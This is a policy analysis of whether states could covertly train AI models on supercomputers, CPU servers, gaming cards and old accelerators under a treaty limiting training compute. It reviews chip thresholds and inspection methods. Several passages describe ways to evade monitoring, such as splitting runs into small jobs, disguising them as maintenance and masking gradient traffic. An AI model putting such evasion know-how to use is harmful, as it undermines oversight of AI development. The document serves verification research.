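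This illustration assumes that the same state also has two supercomputers like China's CNIS and LineShine and takes half of each. The state also takes 100,000 ordinary servers on 25-gigabit links, 9,600 gaming cards and a tenth of the country's large FPGAs. The shares of servers, gaming cards and FPGAs are rounded down from the peak stocks above. The gaming cards are new, so their share is only a comparison.

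| Pool | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents | Site power, MW | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,000 A100s | 5% | 15,400 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Half of CNIS | 8% | 10,700 | Not published | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 servers with matrix units | 0.7% | 28,500 | 100 or more | 7 × 10^24 |
| Half of LineShine | 30% | 5,500 | 21 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 9,600 RTX 5090s | 0.8% | 2,000 | 11 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
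| 7,400 large FPGAs | 1% | 270 | 3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Sum (upper bound) | – | 62,000 | Over 175 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The sum is an upper bound on the compute available to train one model, because these pools could not train a model together by ordinary methods. The servers and supercomputers are fixed in place, and the links between them are too slow to average gradients after every step. In a year the separate pools would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but this would be divided among several models.

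Low-communication training might combine these sites. If each site held its own copy of the model, the effective total would fall by a factor of 1.5 under Epoch AI's rule for eight copies, to about 3.8 × 10^25. That is 50% more than the A100s alone. Nobody has tried this with copies that run at such different speeds on such different chips, and the smaller sites might not be worth the effort of including.

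Together, the six pools equal about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total computing power, and less than a tenth of its median estimate for smuggled chips. The low and high estimates for smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 20 times the total for all six pools. Today, an error in counting accelerators could easily hide more computing power than all this other hardware provides.

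### A middle power

A smaller country might own 1% of the surviving A100s and one supercomputer like Finland's LUMI. If its government took half of each, the supercomputer would provide more compute than the A100s.

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Site power, MW | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of LUMI | 2,250 | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 4,900 A100s | 1,540 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
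| 10,000 servers with matrix units | 2,850 | 10 or more | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 960 RTX 5090s | 200 | 1 | 5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Sum (upper bound) | 6,800 | Over 18 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Half of LUMI could perform 10^24 FLOP in 25 days and 10^25 in about eight months, but 10^26 would take almost seven years, or three and a half at 40% utilisation. Even all the compute in the sum would need 2.8 years, so this country could not train a model near the 2026 frontier unless training becomes more efficient.

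The small country's servers do relatively well. It has 10,000 of them to the large state's 100,000, so each does ten times as much arithmetic between gradient exchanges, and communication over the network takes up only a quarter of the time, compared with more than three quarters for the large state. A small country's hardware can therefore be worth more than its share of the world total suggests.

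A shortage of people and the need for secrecy are more likely to limit a country like this. LUMI is shared with the European Union's programme, so the government could not take half of the machine without other governments noticing.

### The 0.1% estimate

*Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to limit AI development. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records, move them to licensed data centres and audit what happens there. Some people have concluded from it that an agreement could limit unmonitored compute to 0.1% of the world's total.

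That is the optimistic end of a range. The project's supplement on covert projects, as a commenter quotes it under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of AI-relevant compute that China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan well. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection, according to a reply in the same discussion.

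At the *Compute Forecast*'s growth rate, the world would have somewhat more than 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The median is then about 0.7% of that total, seven times the 0.1% figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. The project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

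The range appears to leave out most of the hardware in the tables above. It covers AI-relevant compute, which the *Compute Forecast* estimates from bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. That would include A100s and the accelerators in many supercomputers, but the forecast does not appear to count server CPUs, gaming cards or FPGAs, so their compute would be additional to the range.

How much compute other hardware would add depends on how many accelerators the inspectors miss. If they missed 0.1% of today's 45 million H100-equivalents, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The large state's six pools would increase that by at most 40%. If the inspectors missed 1.4%, the same pools would add only 3%. So other hardware matters little while accelerators are easy to hide, but it becomes a substantial part of the problem once inspectors can account for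 nearly all of them.

### Algorithmic progress

All these comparisons use the compute that training takes today, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and other colleagues had the compute requirement halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

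| Years from now | FLOP needed at 2.8-fold a year | FLOP needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, within a year the large state's A100s could train such a model in 90 days, and in two years the middle power's half of LUMI could do the same. At the slower rate, the large state would reach that point in about a year and a half and the middle power in a little over three years. A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would also allow more capable models each year. After three years of sixfold annual gains, a 10^24 FLOP run would match one of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP today.

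The faster rate is believable because most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. But the two companies that made these models may never have been equally efficient.

Astral Codex Ten warns that if dangerous AI could one day be trained on academic-grade hardware, an agreement between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. The table suggests that such hardware could train models as capable as today's best within a few years, though those models may not be dangerous enough for the warning to apply.

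A hidden project might gain less than these rates suggest, because some improvements only help at large scale. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they could measure in small experiments or find in other papers explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. A state training at 10^24 FLOP would then gain less from a new method than a company training at 10^26 FLOP.

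This is a good reason to doubt that small projects will keep up at the full rate, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years, because everyone already has the transformer. Runs of 10^24 FLOP are also far larger than the experiments, so they would get much of the benefit of any method that improves with scale.

Some gains in training efficiency depend on the hardware. Training in FP8 speeds up an H100 but not an A100. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all the parameters and send each token to the chips holding the experts it needs. These models therefore suit a cluster with large memories and fast links much better than a warehouse of gaming cards. Better training data helps on any chip, and so does training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. A state with old hardware would probably get most of the benefit of better data and less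 of the benefit of new architectures and number formats.

A covert project would also have to learn the new methods. The AI Futures Project argues that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. *Plan A* therefore expands monitored compute and tightly limits algorithmic research. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder", extra compute that a government could quickly redirect if the agreement broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version limiting compute instead would avoid this problem and be easier to enforce. But if research continued freely under that version, the hardware in this section would become more useful every year, even if no state added chips.

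## Which chips an agreement should cover

An agreement that tracks chips needs a rule for which chips count. The best-developed model is the US export rule for AI chips, whose main threshold lies just below Nvidia's A100. A treaty that copied this threshold would leave out most server CPUs, and 100,000 CPU servers could perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Lowering the threshold enough to cover most server CPUs would bring more than 200 million ordinary chips under the treaty and still miss many older servers. For general-purpose hardware, a rule based on the size of a whole facility works better.

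### Ways to measure a chip

A limit on peak FLOP/s alone has to specify a number format, because most accelerators run twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Total processing performance (TPP) avoids this by multiplying speed by length:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the format

An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (990 × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8) formats. If a chip's formats give different scores, the US rule uses the highest.

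A chipmaker could get under a TPP limit by splitting a strong chip into four weaker ones. Each would have a quarter of the TPP but also a quarter of the area, so its performance density (TPP per square millimetre) would stay the same. The US rule therefore uses both measures. Performance density also helps distinguish accelerators from CPUs.

Link speed has worked badly as a criterion. The first version of the US rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia avoided the rule with the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the government dropped the link criterion a year later.

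Memory bandwidth matters most for running models and generating training samples. Nvidia's H20, another chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368, just below a 2,400 threshold, but faster memory than an H100. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has since added a bandwidth measure. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) counts all traffic between a chip and its memory, whether HBM or the GDDR on gaming cards.

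Memory size limits how large a model a group of chips can train. Export rules make little use of it, but it is important in one treaty proposal.

Finally, a rule can be based on whether the maker sells a chip for data centres. Exporters who use one of the rule's exceptions must send BIS a data sheet showing whether it does, according to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. This test exempts most gaming cards, but it depends on how the seller describes the product. It would be useless for a chip whose maker is not public, such as the LX2 in China's LineShine supercomputer.

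### The US export rule in late 2026

The rule is formally called Export Control Classification Number 3A090. Its main thresholds date from October 2023 and form two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips that are not for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above that threshold, a few top gaming cards can qualify for an exception if the exporter notifies the government first, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes.

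The table applies these thresholds to chips from earlier sections. The RTX 5090's score uses its full 16-bit speed of 419 trillion FLOP/s, but Nvidia halves that speed in the mode that training normally needs. The Xeons' densities are calculated from reported chip areas.

| Chip | Peak used, trillion operations/s | TPP | Density | Position under the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 (16-bit) | 2,000 | 2.4 | Outside |
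| Nvidia A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 19 | Upper tier |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 419 (16-bit) | 6,700 | 9 | Upper tier, exception possible |
| Intel Xeon 8580 | 141 (16-bit) | 2,260 | 1.5 | Outside |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 262 (16-bit) | 4,190 | 2.3 | Lower tier |
| LX2, from FP16 | 241 | 3,860 | At least 2.2 | Lower tier |
| LX2, from INT8 | 960 | 7,680 | At least 4.5 | Upper tier |

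The V100 would not be covered, although OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. The LX2 scores above or below the 4,800 threshold depending on which number format is counted. Its higher score comes from integer arithmetic, which is of little use for training. A treaty that counted only floating-point formats would therefore rate it below an A100, while one that copied the US method would put it in the upper tier.

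The rule's numerical test covers any integrated circuit that reaches its thresholds, including CPUs, although the rule's examples include GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs but not CPUs. Most CPUs are too slow to reach the thresholds. The two Xeon results depend on the clock rate, because the rule uses the highest speed theoretically possible. Intel's next server chip, Diamond Rapids, would have a TPP of about 8,400 with 256 cores at 2 GHz, so a fixed threshold of 4,800 would start to cover ordinary servers.

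The licensing policy based on these lines has changed repeatedly. A rule from January 2025 extended licensing for the upper tier worldwide, but BIS began to withdraw it that May and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Guidance from BIS (2026) in May restates an older requirement that covers Chinese-owned companies even when they operate abroad. In January 2026, BIS also relaxed its policy for some chips and now considers exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. An independent laboratory must check samples from each shipment, and the total TPP of a product sold to China may not exceed half the total sold to US customers.

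Two changes to US export rules from November 2026 could be models for a treaty. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies evading the rules by renting computers in third countries. The same rule makes it harder for chip factories to overcome a presumption that advanced logic chips from unapproved designers belong in the upper tier. A treaty could likewise treat an unknown processor as covered until its owner proved otherwise, which would settle cases like the LX2 without a published data sheet.

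### Earlier measures for whole computers

The US government has been revising performance limits for decades. In the 1990s it set them by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary chips kept exceeding the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for "Microprocessors" Controlled by ECCN 3A001* (1999) widened an exception for civilian buyers, citing changes in technology. By early 2002 the exception covered general-purpose processors up to 6,500 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) then raised this to 12,000.

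In April 2006 the government replaced CTP for computers with adjusted peak performance (APP), following an international agreement the previous December (BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*). APP is measured in weighted teraflops. It multiplies the 64-bit speed of each processor in a computer by 0.9 for vector processors, a type once common in supercomputers, or by 0.3 for others, and adds up the results.

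APP is still in force, but it is badly suited to AI. AMD's export figures for its server CPUs list APP but not TPP (AMD, 2026). The largest chip, the EPYC 9965, has an APP of 5.391, which implies a 64-bit speed of about 18 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's B300, a top AI accelerator, has so little 64-bit circuitry that its APP would be about 1.2 even with the higher weight. By APP, the CPU therefore looks more than four times as powerful as the B300. If the CPU did four 16-bit operations for each 64-bit one, its TPP would be only about 1,150, a small fraction of the B300's.

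The history of export limits is a poor guide to how treaty limits should change. Export officials raised their limits because foreign buyers could get similar chips elsewhere and American companies wanted to sell theirs. A treaty that limits what a state can train would have to lower its limits as training becomes more efficient, even while ordinary chips get faster.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

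The proposed treaty limits used in earlier sections come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. To stop developers from lowering the count by changing number formats, it uses either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

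Scher and colleagues argue that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so their main hardware limit applies to groups of chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must go into a declared, monitored facility. A cluster can be chips in one place, chips in separate machines with more than 25 gigabits per second between them, or chips that work together over any network. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include LineShine.

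The draft uses 16 H100s because that number fits its training limits. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They also cost around $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists normally spend. The draft allows for a lower number, such as 8, if 16 proves too high.

The original definition, from November 2025, considered only arithmetic performance. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second test, which also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The aim is to prevent a state from training one model on many small clusters, each just below the limit.

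In ordinary training, each of those clusters has to hold a full copy of the model, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. Under the original definition, a cluster could have had 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for 250 billion parameters. With the memory limit, it can have only 16 A100s (about five H100-equivalents), with 1,280 gigabytes, enough for at most 80 billion parameters. The state would need three times as many sites for the same arithmetic, and would have to train a smaller model or split each copy across sites over slow links. The table shows the largest cluster that stays outside the definition.

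| Chip | Memory per chip, GB | Largest cluster by arithmetic alone | Largest cluster with the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| A100 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| V100 | 32 | 126 | 40 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 37 | 37 |
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series FPGA | 32 | 355 | 40 |
| Xeon 8580 | No accelerator memory | 112 | 112 |

The memory limit is most effective against older accelerators and FPGAs, which have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of covertly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator and are uncertain, but it is clear from the arithmetic that the limit increases both.

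The wording still needs work, because MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the definition refers more broadly to accelerator memory. Gaming cards have no HBM, so only the definition would cover them. An internet café with 161 mid-range cards of 8 gigabytes each would then count as a covered cluster.

The definition is even broader for CPUs. The 112 Xeons in the last row fill only 56 two-socket servers, which a medium-sized company might own. Read literally, the rule would cover most commercial data centres with recent Intel servers. The draft also calls for states to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which makes no sense for a server whose main processor puts it over the limit.

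### What verification researchers leave out

Scher and Thiergart adopt the export rule's definition of an AI chip and conclude that verifiers can leave out most CPUs and most GPUs that are not for data centres, though they add that this may change. They warn that if gaming GPUs could train a large model together, monitoring them would cause serious privacy problems, although whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice anyone trying to gather enough of them.

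Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could also break an agreement. The yields in earlier sections suggest that the answer depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals they compare set one:

| Proposal | Total training compute banned above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|
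| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The exclusions are safe if the agreement limits training to 10^27 FLOP. The large state in the previous section could get at most 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP from a year on all its mixed hardware, including 49,000 A100s. If the limit is 10^25, ordinary servers and gaming cards would not reach it in 90 days, but the LineShine supercomputer would pass it in two and a half months. The exclusions fail at a limit of 10^24, because about 2,500 RTX 5090s in a small data centre could reach it in 90 days, as could 10,000 servers with matrix units on an ordinary network.

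A limit on speed covers the large machines whatever chips they use. LineShine's 16-bit peak is 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP/s, slightly above the limit that Miotti and colleagues propose. El Capitan's peak is more than four times that limit but less than half of Aguirre's limit.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a violation far harder, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. For a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, however, the absolute time matters more than the ratio. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, could perform 10^24 FLOP in half an hour. If an agreement excluded CPUs, LineShine could do the same in about a week, even though it would take nearly 400 times as long.

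### What a lower line would cost

A treaty could try to include the missing hardware by lowering the TPP threshold. The table estimates the effect of three thresholds with no exemption for consumer products. It adds the world stocks of CPUs and gaming cards from earlier sections to the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data, a number that has since grown. It assumes that a quarter of all gaming cards score above 1,600 and provide half of gaming cards' total computing power. The last column shows what 100,000 of the best servers still below the threshold could do on 25-gigabit links.

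| TPP line | Chips covered | Main additions | Compute left outside, H100-equivalents | Yield of 100,000 uncovered servers in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 22 million | Accelerators from the A100 up, top gaming cards | 11 million | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,600 | Up to 95 million | V100s, large CPUs with matrix units, better gaming cards | 4 million | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 250 | About 250 million | Most recent server CPUs, nearly all gaming cards | Under 0.5 million | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

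Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 would cover about 70 million more chips but barely reduce how much training a state could do on CPU servers. A Xeon running its matrix units at 2.3 GHz needs 43 cores to reach 1,600, so a state could use 32-core models. Those servers have about half the arithmetic speed, but on a slow network training would slow by much less than half, because the servers spend most of their time waiting for gradients.

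Even at 250, a treaty would not cover servers from before 2023. The last row is based on a rough guess that these are a quarter as fast as newer servers without matrix units. The treaty would track a quarter of a billion chips, many of them in people's homes, and one large fleet of old servers could still pass 10^24 FLOP.

The line at 1,600 has some value because it covers the V100, the H20 and the LX2. A state could explicitly exempt CPUs and gaming cards below 4,800, so that the line would add perhaps a few million chips instead of 70 million. The exemption for CPUs would need a limit on memory bandwidth, or a future chip like the LX2 would qualify for it. That limit would be easy to set because the LX2's memory is much faster than an ordinary server's.

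### Limits for whole facilities

A state can't train much on servers or gaming cards unless it gathers thousands of them, so for this hardware the size of the system is a better test than the type of chip. US export rules already use a version of this test. They restrict chips that go into a "supercomputer", defined as a system with at least 100 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 32-bit, within about 1,200 cubic metres. About 5,600 of AMD's EPYC 9965 CPUs would meet the speed threshold. But the 64-bit figure is as misleading for AI as adjusted peak performance (APP), and a state could avoid the definition by spreading its servers over a larger building.

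A large power draw is harder to disguise as a small one. The next table compares facilities with the same power capacity, filled with either H100s or servers that have matrix units, at 1,000 of either per megawatt. The facility counts come from a 2023 survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and are probably too low. Only the 10-megawatt row includes network losses, assuming 25-gigabit links between servers.

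| Facility size | Data centres of at least this size | Time to 10^24 FLOP with H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP with servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 3 days | 39 days |
| 1 MW | Somewhere between the rows above and below | 29 days | 290 days |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 290 days | 8 years |

A single limit for all hardware would be either too loose for accelerators or needlessly strict for everything else. Monitoring accelerators in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and other computers in facilities above about 1 megawatt would exempt most small businesses. Several small server sites could still train together unmonitored, but slow links between sites make that harder, and a treaty could count sites with one owner as a single facility. Cloud companies would still have to accept some monitoring of data centres that do no AI work.

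### Limits that tighten over time

Any of these limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep pace, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. At the sixfold annual rate in the previous section, the limit would have to fall to 0.44 after two years. One RTX 5090 has a TPP of 0.42 H100-equivalents, so the treaty would then apply to anyone with two of them.

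The proposal would ban most research into better training methods so that the limits can fall more slowly. It concedes that monitoring home computers may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. The draft also lets the head of its technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

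A treaty could instead start with loose limits and tighten them on a fixed schedule. Scher and colleagues consider this for the first weeks of their agreement, when sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. This gives inspectors time to build capacity, but owners of smaller sites also learn how long they have to hide their chips. That risk is greater for servers and old accelerators, because few governments have records of them. A state could reduce the risk by requiring owners to register all large facilities at the start, even if inspectors did not visit the smaller ones until later.

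## What inspectors could check for each kind of hardware

Inspectors could check a public supercomputer fairly well with existing methods, because it is a single known machine and its operators log every job. Ordinary data centres are harder to check, since there are thousands of them and their customers expect privacy. Nobody knows how many older accelerators still exist, and there are far too many gaming cards to register. For all of this hardware, if a treaty sets a lower limit on training, a smaller gap in the records could hide a violation.

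### National supercomputers

Inspectors can count a supercomputer's processors in one visit, and the number rarely changes during the machine's life. To find out how the machine has been used, they would start with its job records. The scheduling software logs each job's user, project, number of nodes, and start and end times. A long training run would normally appear as a series of large jobs from one project. Under Frontier's 12-hour job limit, for example, a 90-day run would take at least 180 jobs, each starting from the model's last saved copy.

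A state could spread the run over several invented projects. According to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a developer could have disguised the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the machine's total time as well as look for suspicious jobs. The table shows how much of a year a run would take if it used the whole machine. It assumes 21% utilisation, except for LineShine, where it uses the measured training rate.

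| Machine | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 0.3% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Frontier | 1% | 10% | Just over a year |
| LineShine | 2% | 21% | 2 years |
| LUMI | 3.4% | 34% | 3.4 years |

On El Capitan, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 30 hours, which a state could pass off as maintenance. A monthly visit would probably miss it, so inspectors would need continuous records. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be very hard to hide on any of these machines if the records were accurate.

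The state keeps those records and could falsify them. Many users of public machines work abroad, so inspectors could ask a sample of them whether they received the computing time recorded in the logs. Inspectors could also meter power, because full power during supposed maintenance would need an explanation. But Ansari points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power is also a poor guide to the number of operations, because a machine can do far more arithmetic with the same electricity at lower precision. El Capitan's mixed-precision benchmark score, for example, is nine times its 64-bit score.

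Scher and Thiergart rate numerical precision low as a way to tell training from running a finished model, since both can use short number formats. They note that it may help separate AI from other work, which is the more important distinction on a scientific machine. Long periods of 16-bit matrix arithmetic would stand out among 64-bit simulations, but so would legitimate projects such as the AERIS weather model.

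Inspectors would then have to examine the computing job. For non-AI work on AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the code, developing a way to check the computation, or inspecting openly if the work isn't sensitive. Open inspection would suit many public research projects, which already publish their methods.

### Classified machines

El Capitan would be especially hard to inspect because it is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. An inspector who read its code could learn weapons secrets, and even the size and timing of its jobs might reveal something about the research. The United States would be unlikely to share either. Inspectors could still read a power meter outside the building, but weapons simulations, like AI training, run for long periods at high power.

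Searching people and equipment leaving the facility would not help much. In 16-bit format, a model with 300 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes, which fits on one small drive. The state could also use the model without removing it from the facility.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, which is sensible for new buildings, but the weapons laboratory already has its machine and needs it there. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make routine visits to an office secured by the inspectors, so that their employer cannot tell who reported a violation. At a weapons laboratory, the two governments would first have to agree on what employees could say without breaking secrecy laws. If they could not agree, the treaty would have to allow a machine capable of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year to run without outside checks.

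### CPU data centres

For ordinary servers, checking the whole facility is more practical than tracking each chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest registering data centres that have no AI chips but could later install them, perhaps those drawing 1 megawatt or more. They think governments could set up this register in less than a year. The register would also cover sites full of CPUs with matrix units. Inspectors could visit a sample of these sites, count the racks and check which processors the servers contain.

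Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre's power, while measuring each AI chip precisely may require changes to the server design. Metering the whole site is cheaper but less accurate. At a 100-megawatt site, a 2% error could hide about 1,460 H100s, including their cooling and other equipment. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Over the same period, 100,000 ordinary servers with matrix units and 25-gigabit links would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors therefore need to look inside the data centre, where GPU servers are easy to recognise by their size and heat.

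Inspectors could look for training on the CPUs themselves by checking for sustained low-precision matrix arithmetic. A training run would keep the matrix units on thousands of servers active for weeks, while databases and websites make little use of these units and their load usually rises and falls with the time of day. Intel's recent CPUs can count the cycles in which the matrix units are busy, but the owner controls the software that reads the counters. Running a finished language model on CPUs would also produce high counts.

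Network traffic helps to distinguish training from answering users' questions. In the earlier example of 100,000 servers on 25-gigabit links, each server calculates for 7 seconds and then spends 24 seconds sending 75 gigabytes of gradients. The whole fleet repeats this about every half minute, so each server sends roughly 210 terabytes a day. Servers that answer users' questions with separate copies of a model mostly exchange text with them. Network switches can record the volume and timing of traffic without reading its contents, which would protect customers' data.

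A state could make the pattern less obvious by exchanging gradients less often. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Taking thirty local steps per exchange, with the compression used for Covenant-72B, would cut gradient traffic about 2,000-fold. But if 16 servers share each copy of the model, they still have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, so inspectors could look for small groups of servers with heavy internal traffic.

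Automatic classifiers could search for such patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against deliberate evasion. The method also relies partly on measurements from accelerators, so it may not carry over to CPUs. False alarms would be a problem too, since a 5% false-alarm rate at a site running 10,000 ordinary jobs a day would mean 500 cases to investigate daily.

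Bitcoin mines are easier to check because a given model of mining machine performs a known number of hashes per unit of electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that proof of work can confirm that declared mining took place. If a mine's output is only half of what its power use implies, something else may be using the electricity. (A state could credit the mine with another site's hashes, so inspectors would still need to look inside.)

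### Older accelerators

Inspectors can count the A100s in a declared building, but they don't know how many a country should have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Records for V100s and early A100s are even worse.

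Suppose Nvidia's records show that companies in one country bought 100,000 A100s. The government declares that 70,000 are in use, 10,000 were exported and 20,000 were scrapped. Inspectors can confirm the chips in use by reading their serial numbers, and the exports by asking the countries that received them. To confirm the scrapping, they would need recyclers' receipts that list serial numbers, which few owners had any reason to keep. If receipts exist for half of the scrapped chips, 10,000 A100s remain unexplained. At 21% utilisation, those could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to reduce the number unexplained to about 2,000 chips, or 2% of the original purchase.

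Even an honest government would probably have a gap like this, so the gap alone would not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues note that when the International Atomic Energy Agency doubts a nuclear facility's records, it may recount the material there. A recount of chips would reveal errors in the number in use, but it couldn't show what happened to chips supposedly scrapped years earlier.

A first declaration would still be valuable, because any A100 missing from it would be a violation wherever inspectors found it, and they would not have to prove what it had been running. A treaty could also require owners to destroy retired chips in front of an inspector, which would improve the records over time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty tracks all new chips, inspectors need to find hidden ones only when it begins. This helps especially with discontinued chips such as the V100,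 because no more are being made and the hidden ones gradually fail.

If governments keep records now, they could avoid the same gap when today's chips age. Scher and Thiergart urged them to track resales of H100s throughout 2025, while those chips were still fairly new. For large FPGAs, many of which are built into other equipment, the makers' sales records are probably the most practical place to start.

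### Gaming cards

A register of individual gaming cards would have to cover tens of millions of homes, and owners can sell their cards to strangers without paperwork. It would also have to be almost complete, because roughly 3,200 RTX 4090s in a well-organised data centre could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is about 0.2% of the estimated 1.5 million in existence, and a register of privately owned cards would almost certainly miss more than that.

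Large collections of cards are a better target for inspectors because they require bulk purchases, a lot of power and staff. Distributors could report large orders, although a state could avoid this by buying used cards from many sellers. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible for intelligence services to track spending on chips and other data-centre equipment.

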